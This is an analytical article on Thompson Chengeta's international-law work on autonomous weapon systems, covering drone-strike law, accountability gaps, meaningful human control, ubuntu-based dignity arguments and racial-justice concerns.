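# Thompson Chengeta on autonomous weapons, international law and racial justice

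## Chengeta's career and the legal debate he joined

Thompson Chengeta is a Zimbabwean professor of international law at Liverpool John Moores University who works mostly on weapons that choose their own targets. He argues that the law may be unable to hold anyone responsible when such a weapon kills unlawfully, that a machine's decision to kill a person offends human dignity, and that people of colour and the Global South will be harmed most. He campaigns for a treaty banning any such weapon that lacks meaningful human control, so his papers are the work of an advocate as well as a legal specialist.

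An autonomous weapon system (AWS) is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Chengeta and Gift Manyatera use almost the same definition in the Midlands State University law review (2026), but add that artificial intelligence powers the machine. An ordinary armed drone is not an AWS, because a remote operator watches a screen and decides to fire. The same drone would be an AWS if software made that decision.

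Chengeta and Manyatera cite an early report of such a weapon in use. In 2021, a UN panel of experts wrote that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones and similar munitions had hunted down fighters in Libya, and that their programming let them attack without a data link to an operator. The manufacturer disputed this, saying the technology had not got that far and that a human ought to stay involved.

### Education and appointments

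Chengeta took his first law degree at Midlands State University in Zimbabwe, a master's and a doctorate at the University of Pretoria, and another master's at Harvard. According to The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS), he wrote his Pretoria master's thesis on drone killings, his doctoral thesis on autonomous weapons systems (AWS), and his Harvard thesis on human control of military AI.

Christof Heyns, a professor of human rights law who was also at Pretoria, served as the UN's Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions, the independent expert who reports to the UN on unlawful killings. Chengeta worked for Heyns's UN mandate and belonged to the group that researched and drafted Heyns's 2013 report on autonomous weapons, which started the UN debate on the subject. He then went to the University of Southampton as a European Research Council fellow, where he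 led the work on AWS within a larger project on the ethics of drone violence. According to *Thompson Chengeta*, a 2020 profile from the Institute of International and Comparative Law in Africa, the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights had relied on his drone research.

Chengeta was almost certainly on the staff of Liverpool John Moores University (LJMU) by 11 May 2023, when its repository added his book chapter, Chengeta (2022), in *Autonomous weapon systems*. The Centre for Human Rights, University of Pretoria gives 2024 as the year of his appointment, but that is the year he became a professor. LJMU named him in a list of existing colleagues who had applied for the title.

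Chengeta's best-documented outside role is his seat on the UN Secretary-General's disarmament advisory board, which advises on arms limitation and acts as trustee of the UN's disarmament research institute. Dauramanzi reported in *Zimbabwean appointed to UN disarmament board* in late 2023 that Chengeta had been appointed from January 2024. The UN disarmament office's membership list, UNODA's *Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters* (2026), still included him in June 2026.

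The other posts are less well documented because the two profiles that list them are undated, though both were written after the UN appointment. HCSS lists him as a commissioner of the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain. Both HCSS and the Pretoria centre describe him as the Africa lead of Stop Killer Robots, the campaign for a treaty on AWS, as a legal expert for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, and as principal investigator of the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights' study of AI. They differ on his involvement with the International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons, which HCSS describes in the past tense and the centre in the present.

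### Three bodies of law and one drone strike

Much of Chengeta's approach to AWS comes from the law on drones. In October 2013 Heyns gave the UN General Assembly a report on armed drones. Three years later Heyns, Akande, Lawrence Hill-Cawthorne and Chengeta published a much longer version, *The International Law Framework Regulating the Use of Armed Drones*. The United States had by then been striking suspected militants in Pakistan for over a decade. According to Bureau of Investigative Journalism figures cited in the paper, the strikes killed at least 2,300 people there between 2004 and 2014, 420 of them known to be civilians, including about 150 children.

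Three bodies of law bear on a strike like that.

*Jus ad bellum* is the law on when a state may use force against another state. The UN Charter forbids such force, except in self-defence or where the Security Council authorises it. The prohibition does not apply if the other state consents.

International humanitarian law (IHL, or *jus in bello*) governs how parties fight an armed conflict, regardless of who started it or why. It does not apply outside armed conflict.

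International human rights law (IHRL) sets out what states owe individuals. It governs policing and other uses of force outside armed conflict, and continues to apply in war.

The central claim of the 2016 article is that a drone strike is lawful only if it satisfies every body of law that applies to it. Complying with one does not make up for violating another, because the duties are owed to different parties. *Jus ad bellum* primarily protects states, so a state can consent to force on its own territory. IHRL and some of IHL protect individuals directly, and a government cannot waive an individual's right to life. Similarly, self-defence can excuse crossing a border but not killing the wrong person there.

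The tests can give different results for the same strike. In a hypothetical case, State A has been fighting an armed group for two years. One night its drone fires a missile at a farmhouse in State B and kills a member of the group as he sleeps inside.

Suppose that he raised the group's money and that B's president had agreed to the strike. The strike is then lawful under *jus ad bellum*. Consent must be given beforehand by the top of the government, and both states must understand its limits, but they may keep it secret. The strike must also comply with IHL, which applies if the fighting is an armed conflict. This requires that the group be organised enough (a command structure, a headquarters, an ability to plan operations) and the violence intense enough, and after two years of war we can assume both. A may then attack the group's fighters because of their role, even while they sleep.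 But the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) reads IHL as counting people as fighters only if their continuous function is to take a direct part in hostilities. Financiers, recruiters and trainers remain civilians. On this reading, A has breached IHL by killing a civilian, and the president's consent does not make the killing lawful. The killing also breaches IHRL under the approach of the International Court of Justice, which uses IHL to decide whether a killing in war is arbitrary.

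In a variation on this case, the man is a commander, B has not consented to the strike, and B's police have offered to arrest him and are able to do so. IHL allows A to attack a commander, provided the expected harm to nearby civilians is not excessive in relation to the military advantage. But without B's consent, A must also justify using force on B's territory as self-defence. This requires a grave armed attack that is under way or imminent, and a response that is necessary and proportionate to stopping it. Where the enemy is a group rather than a state, Heyns and colleagues treat force as necessary only if the host state is unwilling or unable to act. Because B was willing and able to arrest the commander, the strike is unlawful even though IHL allowed A to kill him.

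In the final case, there is no war. The group is a loose network that has carried out two bombings, and B again consents. Neither the group's organisation nor the violence reaches the threshold of armed conflict, and a single missile is unlikely to change that, so IHRL applies and IHL does not. State agents may then kill intentionally only as a last resort, to protect life against an imminent threat. A sleeping man poses no such threat, regardless of what he planned last year. Drones are badly suited to this standard because they can hardly ever capture anyone.

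The word "imminent" has two meanings in these tests, and the four lawyers think governments have exploited the ambiguity or at least confused the two. An imminent attack on the state may permit self-defence under *jus ad bellum*, while IHRL requires that the person targeted pose an imminent threat to someone's life. They criticise a 2013 US Justice Department white paper for conflating these meanings.

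The law is less settled than this scheme suggests. The International Court of Justice has twice indicated that self-defence does not cover attacks by groups acting independently of a state. Heyns and colleagues respond by pointing to what states have done since the attacks of 11 September 2001. Military lawyers complain that the ICRC's test favours armed groups, since a state's soldiers can lawfully be targeted even when their jobs involve no fighting.

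The argument is probably weakest on IHRL. Human rights treaties normally protect people within a state's "jurisdiction", but drones kill in places where the attacker controls neither the territory nor the person. In *Bankovic* (2001), the European Court of Human Rights held that people who died when NATO bombed a Serbian radio station were outside the attacking states' jurisdiction. Later rulings have narrowed that decision, but the United States and Israel deny that the main UN treaty on civil and political rights binds them abroad. Heyns and colleagues reply that customary law forbids arbitrary killing everywhere, and that a duty to refrain from killing, unlike a duty to protect, should not depend on controlling territory. They openly call this reading "normatively desirable". If A rejects it, then in the last version of the farmhouse strike, with no war and with B's consent, none of the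 three bodies of law stops A from firing, and the only remaining obligation is B's duty to protect people on its territory.

### From drones to autonomous weapons

Chengeta had come to the subject earlier and on his own. He prepared his Pretoria master's dissertation, *Are U.S drone targeted killings within the confines of the law?* (2011), at the International Criminal Court in The Hague. LJMU's list of his publications, *Dr Thompson Chengeta*, includes a separate paper with nearly the same title. In the dissertation's abstract, he worries about soldiers who grew up on video games and now kill with joysticks, far from the consequences. He asks whether they will still value the right to life and whether killing will become more attractive than capture. He also asks whether the standard of intelligence will slip and whether commanders will accept more civilian deaths.

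The 2016 article gives legal answers to some of these. Neither being a man of military age in an area of known terrorist activity nor carrying a gun makes someone a target. An attacker who is in doubt must presume that a person is a civilian. The four lawyers also see a potential advantage in drones. They argue that because a drone can watch a house for so long, its operators can learn more than other attackers could, so the law can reasonably require more care from them.

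They conclude that drones are not illegal in themselves, that existing law is adequate to govern them, and that states should stop bending that law. In a footnote, they distinguish lethal autonomous robots as a case where there is less agreement that the weapon is lawful. Chengeta argues that existing law falls short on AWS, but he still treats drones as the best guide to what will happen.

He has two reasons, both of which go back to Heyns's 2013 report. First, Chengeta and Manyatera expect states to use AWS beyond recognised battlefields, as they did with counter-terrorism drones, which they used in countries where no armed conflict may have existed. Heyns had warned that governments might come to treat the whole world as one perpetual battlefield. Second, a weapon that spares a government's own soldiers lowers the threshold for using force, so leaders use it in situations where they would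 once have negotiated or done nothing.

This forecast is plausible, though it rests on analogy. Drones had already taken the pilot out of danger, so it is unclear how much more tempting it would be to use force without a remote operator. The added temptation would most likely come from scale, because a state that needs neither an operator nor a data link for each weapon can send many more of them. The Libyan case fits the forecast only partly. If the UN panel was right, the weapons attacked without a link to an operator, but they did so during an armed conflict, where IHL clearly applied.

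### From the Human Rights Council to the CCW

Heyns presented his report on autonomous weapons to the UN Human Rights Council in 2013. The report covered all three bodies of law. As Chengeta and Manyatera recount in the Midlands State University article, Heyns asked whether machines without human judgment could comply with IHL and whether they could meet the policing standard that an officer may kill only to save a life in immediate danger. He also raised the risk to peace between states.

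Some states soon pressed to move the subject elsewhere, and since 2014 they have discussed it under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). This is a 1980 treaty for banning or restricting particular weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or strike civilians indiscriminately. Its protocols deal with such things as landmines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The CCW works by consensus, which means that one determined state can hold up the rest. The first talks were informal. Since 2017 a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), a body of the treaty's member states, has conducted them. (Chengeta and Manyatera date the group to 2014, three years too early.)

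States had reasons to negotiate in the CCW. The major military powers belong to it, which Canada has cited as an advantage, and the GGE commended it in its guiding principles for balancing military necessity against humanitarian concerns. But Chengeta objects to negotiating there mainly because the treaty's first article confines it to armed conflict. It therefore doesn't cover police use of AWS or whether a state had any right to send one across a border.

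## Who is responsible when an autonomous weapon kills unlawfully, and what human control requires

When a soldier kills a civilian unlawfully, the soldier, an officer or their state is usually responsible. Chengeta argues that when an AWS does the same, there may be nobody responsible. Lawyers call this an accountability gap, meaning that a court could not attribute the killing to any legally responsible person. McDougall (2019) notes in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Accountability* that the states in the GGE have agreed that nobody can transfer accountability to a machine.

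Chengeta made the argument in his Pretoria doctoral thesis, *The challenges of increased autonomy in weapon systems* (2015), and again in "Accountability Gap" in the *Denver Journal of International Law & Policy* (2016). According to the thesis abstract, he considers the responsibility of individuals, commanders, companies and states, and finds that AWS create problems for each. He is as concerned with victims as with punishment. International law gives victims a right to a remedy, which they may lose if there is no one to hold responsible. He limits the claim to AWS without meaningful human control, so his view of responsibility depends on his view of control.

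### The Zaporizhzhia strike

On 6 July 2026, Russian drones attacked a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. The New York Times reported in August that software on board one of the drones had picked the target.

Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone* (2026) summarises the evidence from Ukrainian officials and specialists who had examined wreckage. The drones had cameras but no antennas, and about six flew together without transmitting radio signals. They carried Nvidia minicomputers that cost a few hundred dollars. Experts who read the code on one of these computers said it showed which kinds of target the drone had learned to recognise. A person was still involved at an earlier stage. It seems that an operator programmed the drone to fly to a particular place, such as the petrol station, and the drone then chose what to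 hit there, such as propane tanks.

This evidence comes from one side in the war, and the wreckage reporters photographed was not from the drone that killed the three people. CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026), drawing on the same reporting, adds that this drone hit a wall and exploded before it reached its target, scattering shrapnel, as a remotely piloted drone could also have done.

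Chengeta wrote about responsibility and control years before this strike, so the application of his argument to it is not his own.

### The operator

A prosecutor would probably start with the operator. For the war crime of attacking civilians, the prosecutor must show that the accused directed an attack, that civilians were its object, and that the accused intended them to be. The attack must also have taken place in an armed conflict that the accused knew about. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, the accused must generally have acted with "intent and knowledge". Knowing that a result will follow in the ordinary course of events is enough, but in the *Katanga* case the court took this to mean virtual certainty. Neither recklessness (knowingly taking an unreasonable risk) nor carelessness is enough.

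Chengeta thinks autonomy makes intent hard to prove. In a 2018 post for the European Society of International Law, *What Level of Human Control Over Autonomous Weapon Systems is Required by International Law?*, he considers a weapon that selects targets, makes the legal judgments and releases force without human input. He says it is then difficult, if not impossible, to determine what the operator intended.

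Suppose an operator sends an AWS to search a district for military fuel trucks, and it destroys a civilian tanker and kills the driver. The operator meant to attack something, but did not mean to attack a civilian and was far from certain that the weapon would do so. McDougall agrees that such cases are hard to prosecute, because neither the programming nor the operator's commands determine what the weapon will do in given circumstances. The operator could also plead mistake of fact, which is a defence if the mistake means the operator lacked the required intent or knowledge.

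But she also describes cases in which a prosecutor would have a good chance, because a person knew enough before the attack to be guilty. An operator might deliberately give the weapon unlawful targeting parameters. Someone might send it into a crowded area knowing that it cannot reliably tell civilians from fighters. Or an officer might keep using the weapon after an error in its software comes to light.

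The Zaporizhzhia strike looks more like these cases than like the fuel tanker. If the operator knew that the petrol station served civilians and had no military use, the operator chose an unlawful target and the drone only selected which part of it to hit. The prosecutor would still have to prove that knowledge, since an army's fuel supplies can be a lawful target. A charge of unlawful killing would also require proof that the operator knew people would die. None of this depends much on what the software did in the last few seconds, so the strike may not be a good example of an accountability gap, even if it is a good example of an AWS.

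### The commander

A commander who orders a war crime can be directly guilty of it. Command responsibility instead makes commanders liable for crimes they failed to prevent or punish. The prosecutor must show that the commander had effective control over the people who committed the crime, knew or should have known about it, and failed to take reasonable measures. In *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability*, Zamani (2025) discusses how autonomy makes these requirements harder to apply.

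Some lawyers have proposed adapting command responsibility to AWS, with the weapon in the position of a subordinate, because proving that a commander "should have known" is much easier than proving intent. In his thesis, Chengeta rejects this as "faulty and unworkable". Spadaro argues convincingly in *A Weapon is No Subordinate* that the doctrine presupposes a relationship between human beings, and that control over a subordinate differs from control over a weapon. An officer can train a soldier to obey the law and punish one who breaks it, but it makes no sense to do either with a drone.

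Treating the human operator as the subordinate, instead of the drone, does not help much. Command responsibility requires that a subordinate committed a crime, and in the fuel tanker case the operator did not. The commander might still be directly liable for sending out a weapon known to be indiscriminate, but the prosecutor would again have to prove intent and knowledge.

### The programmer and the manufacturer

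The programmer is judged by the same standard as the operator but is much further removed from the killing. Someone who wrote targeting code years before a war could hardly have known about the armed conflict in which the weapon killed. Unless the programmer sabotaged the code, a fault in it is likely to be carelessness at most.

The International Criminal Court cannot try companies. A civil claim for compensation does not usually require intent, but Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015) found "significant hurdles" under both civil and criminal law. The resale of parts may be one such hurdle. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, reports that Nvidia does not sell the Zaporizhzhia drone's minicomputer in Russia but that it is available through resale markets. It would be hard to show that the maker of a general-purpose computer is responsible for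 what a stranger does with it after a resale.

Chengeta also rejects the suggestion that responsibility be split among everyone involved. In the 2018 post he argues that human control is not the sum of what designers, manufacturers and operators each do, and that each of them has to meet a separate legal standard. He seems clearly right about criminal law, where someone who knows only part of what a guilty person would have to know is not guilty, even if others involved know the rest.

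### The state

The claim that nobody is responsible is weakest when applied to states. A state is responsible for conduct that is attributable to it and breaches one of its obligations. What its armed forces do is attributable to it, and generally nobody has to prove intent. McDougall says she has seen no convincing argument that AWS raise any special problem here. Pacholska agrees, although she accepts that some military AI makes individual responsibility harder to establish. If Russian forces launched the drone at Zaporizhzhia unlawfully, Russia is responsible whether a pilot or a chip selected the propane tanks as the target.

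In practice this may be of little use to the families, who have few ways to make a foreign state pay. But the same would be true if an ordinary missile had killed their relatives.

The state's liability doesn't replace a criminal trial, because the two serve different purposes. According to McDougall, most people who worry about the gap think other kinds of liability fail to reflect how serious an unlawful killing is. That position is reasonable, but it describes a narrower gap than "nobody is responsible", namely that there may be no individual whom a court could convict.

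### Does the gap count against the weapon?

McDougall accepts that current law would often leave no individual to convict, but she argues that this has no bearing on whether to ban or restrict AWS. In her view, states should first decide which weapons IHL ought to allow, and can then amend the criminal law if they want someone to be punishable.

The obvious amendment would be to make recklessness enough for a conviction. That would cover an officer who knowingly takes an unreasonable risk with an AWS, but McDougall doubts that it would cover everyone. An operator who uses the weapon as any reasonable person would is not reckless, even if it kills a civilian. There seems little reason to convict that operator, so in some of these cases it may be right that no one is prosecuted.

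Chengeta could answer in two ways. He could argue that victims already have a right to a remedy, so the gap would breach existing law and is more than a shortcoming in criminal law. The state's liability partly meets this point. He could also make the political argument that states that cannot agree on rules for the weapon are unlikely to agree to prosecute more of their own soldiers for using it.

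The international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller raises a more damaging objection, that human mistakes leave the same gap. Bo (2025) sets out Heller's argument in a reply to him, *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*. Heller expects AWS to target more accurately than people because they lack human biases, negative emotions and psychological limits. If a pilot honestly mistakes a civilian tanker for a military one and destroys it, the pilot lacks the intent for a war crime and goes unpunished. It seems odd to object to an AWS on the ground that the same mistake would also go unpunished.

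Bo rejects this comparison's framing of humans against machines. She describes the gap as a problem about people who have little or no control over a partly autonomous weapon. She has a point, because people still tested the AWS, approved it and sent it out, and they may have known roughly how often it makes mistakes. A pilot's misjudgement is usually a single event, while a fault in targeting software is present in every copy. It is less clear that an army has made an honest mistake when it knowingly accepts a certain rate of error.

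Heller's expectation about accuracy is a forecast, and some lawyers would object to AWS even if it came true. Shany and Shereshevsky's *Programmed to Obey* (2025) points out that the law of war permits soldiers to attack legitimate targets but does not oblige them to. The article treats people's capacity to hold back from lawful attacks as central to how law restrains war. That is a good reason to want people involved, but it is separate from accountability. On accountability alone, Heller's comparison holds up for isolated and honest mistakes. Chengeta's argument is stronger where people launch a weapon whose behaviour they cannot predict and current law does not treat doing so as a crime.

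### Chengeta's test for human control

Chengeta's remedy is to keep a person close enough to each decision that intent remains provable. He developed it in an article for a New York University law journal, *Defining the Emerging Notion of "Meaningful Human Control" in Weapon Systems* (2017), and the 2018 post gives a short version. He starts by asking what level of control the law requires, a question he takes from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), the group he serves as a legal expert. Ethics and military practice can help to explain why control matters, but in his view binding law has to set the standard. (He also treats human control as a principle of human rights law.)

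Control must rest with the operator, meaning the combatant, fighter or police officer who uses the weapon. The operator must exercise it in real time over target selection, legal judgments and the release of force, and the weapon must depend on human input for all three.

Control at the design stage cannot replace the operator's control. The programmer has a separate duty, which follows from the operator's. If the law requires the operator to make every targeting decision, the programmer must not build a weapon that can make them.

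No weapon could pass this test while operating as an AWS, because an AWS by definition acts without that input. Requiring this kind of control would in effect ban AWS, which is what Chengeta wants a treaty to do.

If the reports are accurate, the Zaporizhzhia drone does not meet the requirement for human control. The drone selected its own target at a location the operator had chosen, and because it had no antenna, it could not have received any human input at that point.

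Chengeta would not be satisfied by an operator who approves whatever the computer suggests. Kwik's *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (2022) cites him on automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. This is a problem for any rule that relies on an operator, because someone with a few seconds to check each target may add little judgment yet would be the easiest person to blame.

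The test may also be too broad. McDougall mentions the Phalanx, an existing close-in defence gun, among the systems some writers already count as AWS. Such a gun may have to fire at an incoming missile faster than anyone could approve the shot. Read literally, Chengeta's test would forbid this, although the target is a missile and the accountability gap hardly arises.

### Rival definitions

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from Article 36, a British NGO that shares its name with the treaty rule on reviewing new weapons. In a post for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, Heather Roff, who calls herself one of the concept's original authors, attributes its earliest version to Richard Moyes of Article 36. Crootof (2016), in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"*, credits the NGO's briefing paper for the 2014 CCW talks with making the phrase influential. It spread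 quickly, partly because states could read it in different ways. One state might require a person to approve every action, another might accept a person who can veto the weapon's actions, and a third might think programming is control enough.

Article 36 later listed four elements, which Crootof sets out:

- The technology is predictable, reliable and transparent.
- The user has accurate information about the outcome sought, the technology and the context.
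- A person exercises timely judgment and can intervene in time.
- Someone is accountable to a certain standard.

Chengeta wants a human decision on each target. Article 36's approach is similar but looser, because it has asked for human moral reasoning over "individual attacks", and one attack may involve several objects. A person could perhaps approve an attack on a group of vehicles and let the weapon choose which to hit first, provided that someone could still step in.

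Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, start from the premises that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control, and that a person who presses a button because a computer prompts it, without understanding the situation, is not really in control. Chengeta would agree with both. But in a later post Roff says that people have misunderstood meaningful human control, and that it means a set of processes and rules, which would include doctrine, testing and planning, not physical control over the weapon. For Chengeta these may all be necessary, but they cannot make up for an operator's absence when the weapon selects a target.

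These definitions give different results for the Zaporizhzhia drone. It fails Article 36's requirement of timely intervention and ICRAC's conditions, which include a means of quickly calling off the attack. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, asks instead for informed decisions, enough information to judge that the attack is lawful, and a tested weapon with a trained operator. A drone with no antenna could pass that test if it were reliable and its operator knew the site well. On Roff's approach, the result would depend on the rules and procedures under which Russian forces launched the Zaporizhzhia drone.

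### The American objection to "control"

The United States objects to the word "control". The Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is "Meaningful Human Control" in LAWS Regulation?* (2025) describes this objection and the growing support for the standard in states' 2024 submissions to the UN Secretary-General. US policy instead requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Roff thinks the two phrases amount to the same thing, which may be true on her reading but isn't on Chengeta's. A commander can exercise judgment before launch, by studying the weapon, the area and the likely targets, and then have no control over what the weapon selects. Crootof cites a report that an American delegate at the 2014 talks implied that people would of course control autonomous weapons, since people program them.

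Other lawyers have defended a similar view. *Autonomous control is human control*, a post on the ICRC's law blog, argues that IHL requires human attackers to do everything feasible to hit only lawful targets and limit civilian harm, and that relying on an AWS may sometimes be a way to do so. A piece in Just Security describes control as distributed across design, command and operation, with no single person bearing all the responsibility. This is probably a more realistic picture of how armies work than Chengeta's, but it is also the arrangement that worries him, because criminal courts convict individuals.

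Some states object that "meaningful human control" is too vague to be law. Chengeta partly agrees. He endorses the African Group's statement that the substance matters, not the name, and he wants existing law to supply the content. But existing law doesn't clearly contain his answer. It makes people responsible for complying with the rules on targeting, and the two sides dispute whether people must also make each decision in real time.

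Crootof is less concerned about vagueness, because states often agree on a loose principle first and work out the details later. Her one limit is that nobody should interpret human control in a way that undermines the protections civilians already have under IHL. If an AWS spared more civilians than a human operator would, Chengeta's test would conflict with that limit.

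## Dignity, African values and racial justice

Chengeta thinks it is wrong for a machine to decide to kill a person, whoever the person is, and he explains why in *Dignity, ubuntu, humanity and autonomous weapon systems (AWS) debate* (2016). He would object to an AWS even if it could identify fighters more accurately than any soldier and a court could always find someone to punish when it failed.

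### Ubuntu and dignity

*Ubuntu* means roughly "humanity" in the Nguni languages of southern Africa, and its root means "person". Shona speakers in Zimbabwe say *unhu* or *hunhu*. Chengeta traces the first written account of ubuntu as a philosophy of government to the Zimbabwean author Samkange, who published it in 1980 as the country became independent. Samkange held that to be human is to affirm one's own humanity by recognising other people's. *The Intersection Between Kantian Human Dignity and Ubuntu/Hunhu* explains that, on this view, nobody has dignity alone, because it grows through relationships and moral conduct.

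Chengeta argues that if people become persons through one another, they owe each other recognition, even as enemies. Someone about to use force gives that recognition by deliberating about what the act means and whether there is good reason for it. Chengeta writes that this is when "homage is paid to human dignity". A machine has no moral awareness and cannot deliberate in this sense, so if an army leaves the decision to a machine, the victim dies without anyone having recognised them as a person. He borrows two images from other writers, a mousetrap, which kills anything heavy enough that touches the bait, and Heyns's "mechanized pesticide".

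This argument depends less on ubuntu than the title suggests. The step about deliberation comes mostly from the Stoics, Kant and the legal scholar Aharon Barak, and a reader who had never heard of ubuntu could accept it. Other writers have drawn different conclusions from African ideas of dignity. A Pretoria philosophy thesis, *Robots and dignity from an Afro-communitarian perspective* (2024), finds clear cases in which AI would undermine dignity and others in which it would enhance it. *Regulating Autonomous Weapon Systems* uses ubuntu to argue for collective human accountability, which is in tension with Chengeta's view that control must rest with the operator.

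### Is it worse than a missile?

A missile doesn't know what death is either. Chengeta's answer would presumably be that a person chose its target.

That answer works well for a drone pilot who has watched one man for hours. It works less well for a gun crew that shells a trench without knowing who is in it, or for a soldier who lays a landmine, which is more like a mousetrap than any robot is. Neither the crew nor the soldier deliberates about the individual who dies. If dignity requires that, much of ordinary warfare violates it. If deliberating about the attack as a whole is enough, an operator who studies an enemy depot and sends an AWS there has met the requirement too. Death by AWS therefore seems to differ from these other deaths only in degree, depending on how much somebody considered about the eventual victim and how long beforehand.

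Chengeta also says it may not matter if the person deliberates and then does the wrong thing, because knowing right from wrong already acknowledges the victim's dignity. This is hard to accept, because the perpetrators of the Rwandan genocide were humans who could deliberate, and that did nothing for the dignity of the people they killed. Chengeta recalls in the same article that they called their victims cockroaches and snakes.

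Heyns (2017) argues that the rights to life and dignity would rule out full autonomy even if AWS became clearly better than people at targeting and could save many lives. Chengeta agrees, and cites a 2006 judgment in which Germany's Constitutional Court struck down a law that let the defence minister order the shooting down of a hijacked passenger plane. The court reasoned that killing the passengers to save other people would treat them as objects. But an army that picks the more accurate of two weapons isn't killing anyone as a means of saving someone else. If it picks the less accurate one out of respect for dignity, more civilians, who also have dignity, may die. Sharkey (2018) seems right to advise opponents of AWS not to rely only on dignity.

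### Race and "machine error"

The dignity argument applies to every victim equally. But in his 2022 chapter for Chatham House and the Brookings Institution, Chengeta expects states to use AWS in policing and counterterrorism, and people of colour and Muslim civilians to suffer most from both.

His evidence is how force is already used without autonomous weapons. He cites a 2020 report by the UN Committee on the Elimination of Racial Discrimination, the independent experts who monitor the treaty against racial discrimination. The committee criticised racial profiling, brutality and excessive force by police in the United States. It found that officers used disproportionate force against people of colour, armed or unarmed, and it blamed institutions as well as individual officers. Chengeta says UN bodies have raised similar concerns about France, Israel and the United Kingdom.

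Chengeta also argues that autonomous weapons would widen an accountability gap that already exists for Black people killed by police and for victims of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Black Lives Matter protesters complained that officers who killed Black people went unpunished, and nobody prosecuted the leaders who authorised the invasion.

He illustrates this with the murder of George Floyd, a Black man, by the Minneapolis police officer Derek Chauvin in 2020. Chengeta argues that the protests were so forceful partly because the public could see Chauvin do it. If an AWS had killed Floyd, there would have been no officer to watch, and the authorities could have blamed the death on machine error. Chengeta draws on the sociologist Robin DiAngelo, who argues that many white people think of racism only as deliberate acts by bad people. Because a machine has no intentions, people who think this way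 would see no racism to discuss.

This is a real danger, but software could also make racism easier to prove. Nobody can rerun an officer's split-second decision with a white suspect, but investigators can test a program on thousands of faces and count its mistakes. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru did this in 2018 with commercial software that classified people by gender. It misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Such tests only help if outsiders can access the software, and armies and police forces have reasons to keep it secret. Chengeta's worry is much more serious when they keep it secret.

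Chengeta's prediction about who will be harmed is less well supported than his account of past discrimination. He cites Bugsplat and SKYNET, programs the United States used in Iraq and Pakistan. But Bugsplat estimated the damage from a strike, SKYNET searched phone records for suspects, and people still decided whether to fire. The reported use of autonomous weapons in Libya fits his expectation about where states will use them, but the Zaporizhzhia strike does not, since it killed Ukrainians in a war between two European states.

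### "Unintended engagements"

Chengeta sees the excuse of machine error already in US policy. The US Department of Defense uses the term "unintended engagement" for force that damages people or objects its operators did not mean to target. In papers for the GGE, the United States applied the term to accidental attacks on civilians and to attacks on targets whose situation had changed since authorisation. It promised practical steps to reduce the risk.

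He asks which civilians these accidents will happen to, and suspects that officials can discuss them calmly because the victims will not be people they know. He also objects that IHL requires armies to refrain from indiscriminate and disproportionate attacks, and that the idea of merely reducing or minimising unintended engagements "is not found in IHL and human rights language".

This overstates the law. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires attackers to take all feasible precautions to avoid, and in any event to minimize, incidental harm to civilians. They must also do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. The law allows for some mistakes, so a policy of reducing the risk of mistakes is part of what it requires. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but the ICRC considers these duties customary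 law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the treaty.

Chengeta is right that the duty to minimise harm adds to the prohibitions and cannot replace them. An army that cut its indiscriminate attacks from ten to five would still have broken the law five times. The American papers may also be less useful as an excuse than he fears, because they list coding errors, jamming, spoofing and unanticipated situations among the possible causes of failure. A government that has published such a list will find it harder to claim later that nobody could have foreseen the failure.

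### Arkin's case for the machine

The American roboticist Ronald Arkin, like Heller, expects that machines free of human emotions could do better in war than people. Since a robot has no life to protect, it can hold its fire until the target is confirmed, whereas a soldier might shoot first. Arkin considers a ban premature at best because it would give up a chance to reduce soldiers' atrocities and mistakes.

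Chengeta's own evidence helps this argument, because everything the UN committee described was done by people. Police officers who shoot unarmed people often say they feared for their lives. A robot could wait to see whether a man was holding a gun or a phone. Human Rights Watch, which wants a treaty on AWS, acknowledges that soldiers and police officers violate rights too.

In 2016 Chengeta accepted that robots would not act out of malice and might save civilians. His reply to Arkin was about supervision. Arkin had pointed out that some existing weapons run with very little of it, and asked at what level a human needed to be involved. Chengeta answered that being able to supervise a machine offers little reassurance if it can kill without supervision, because supervision may dwindle once armies deploy it. This concern is sensible, but it does not address whether the machine would behave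 better than a human.

A more direct reply is that software can be biased without malice. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *Urgent Need for Treaty on Autonomous Weapon Systems* says that AI weapons would most likely discriminate because of their developers' biases and the opacity of machine learning. "Most likely" is stronger than the evidence allows, because face-recognition errors show that such failures are possible but not how often a particular weapon would make them. The disagreement with Arkin is largely an empirical one about whether a given system makes fewer mistakes than the people it replaces, and whether those mistakes fall less heavily on one group.

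### Digital dehumanisation and the 2023 talks

Stop Killer Robots objects more broadly to what it calls digital dehumanisation, in which machines reduce people to data when making decisions that affect them, with killing as the extreme case. It argues that police databases built on racial profiling already lead to heavier policing of marginalised communities, that AI will reproduce this pattern, and that automating violence risks more biased killings.

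Chengeta works for the campaign, but his chapter is more concerned with history and with how societies avoid responsibility. In their Midlands State University article, he and Manyatera add that Western and Chinese companies have sought African faces to train facial recognition. The two lawyers compare this to colonial extraction, except that the data may help to kill the people who supplied it. They also write that AWS rely heavily on facial recognition, but not every AWS does. The Zaporizhzhia drone apparently looked for things like propane tanks, and bias in recognising faces would not affect that.

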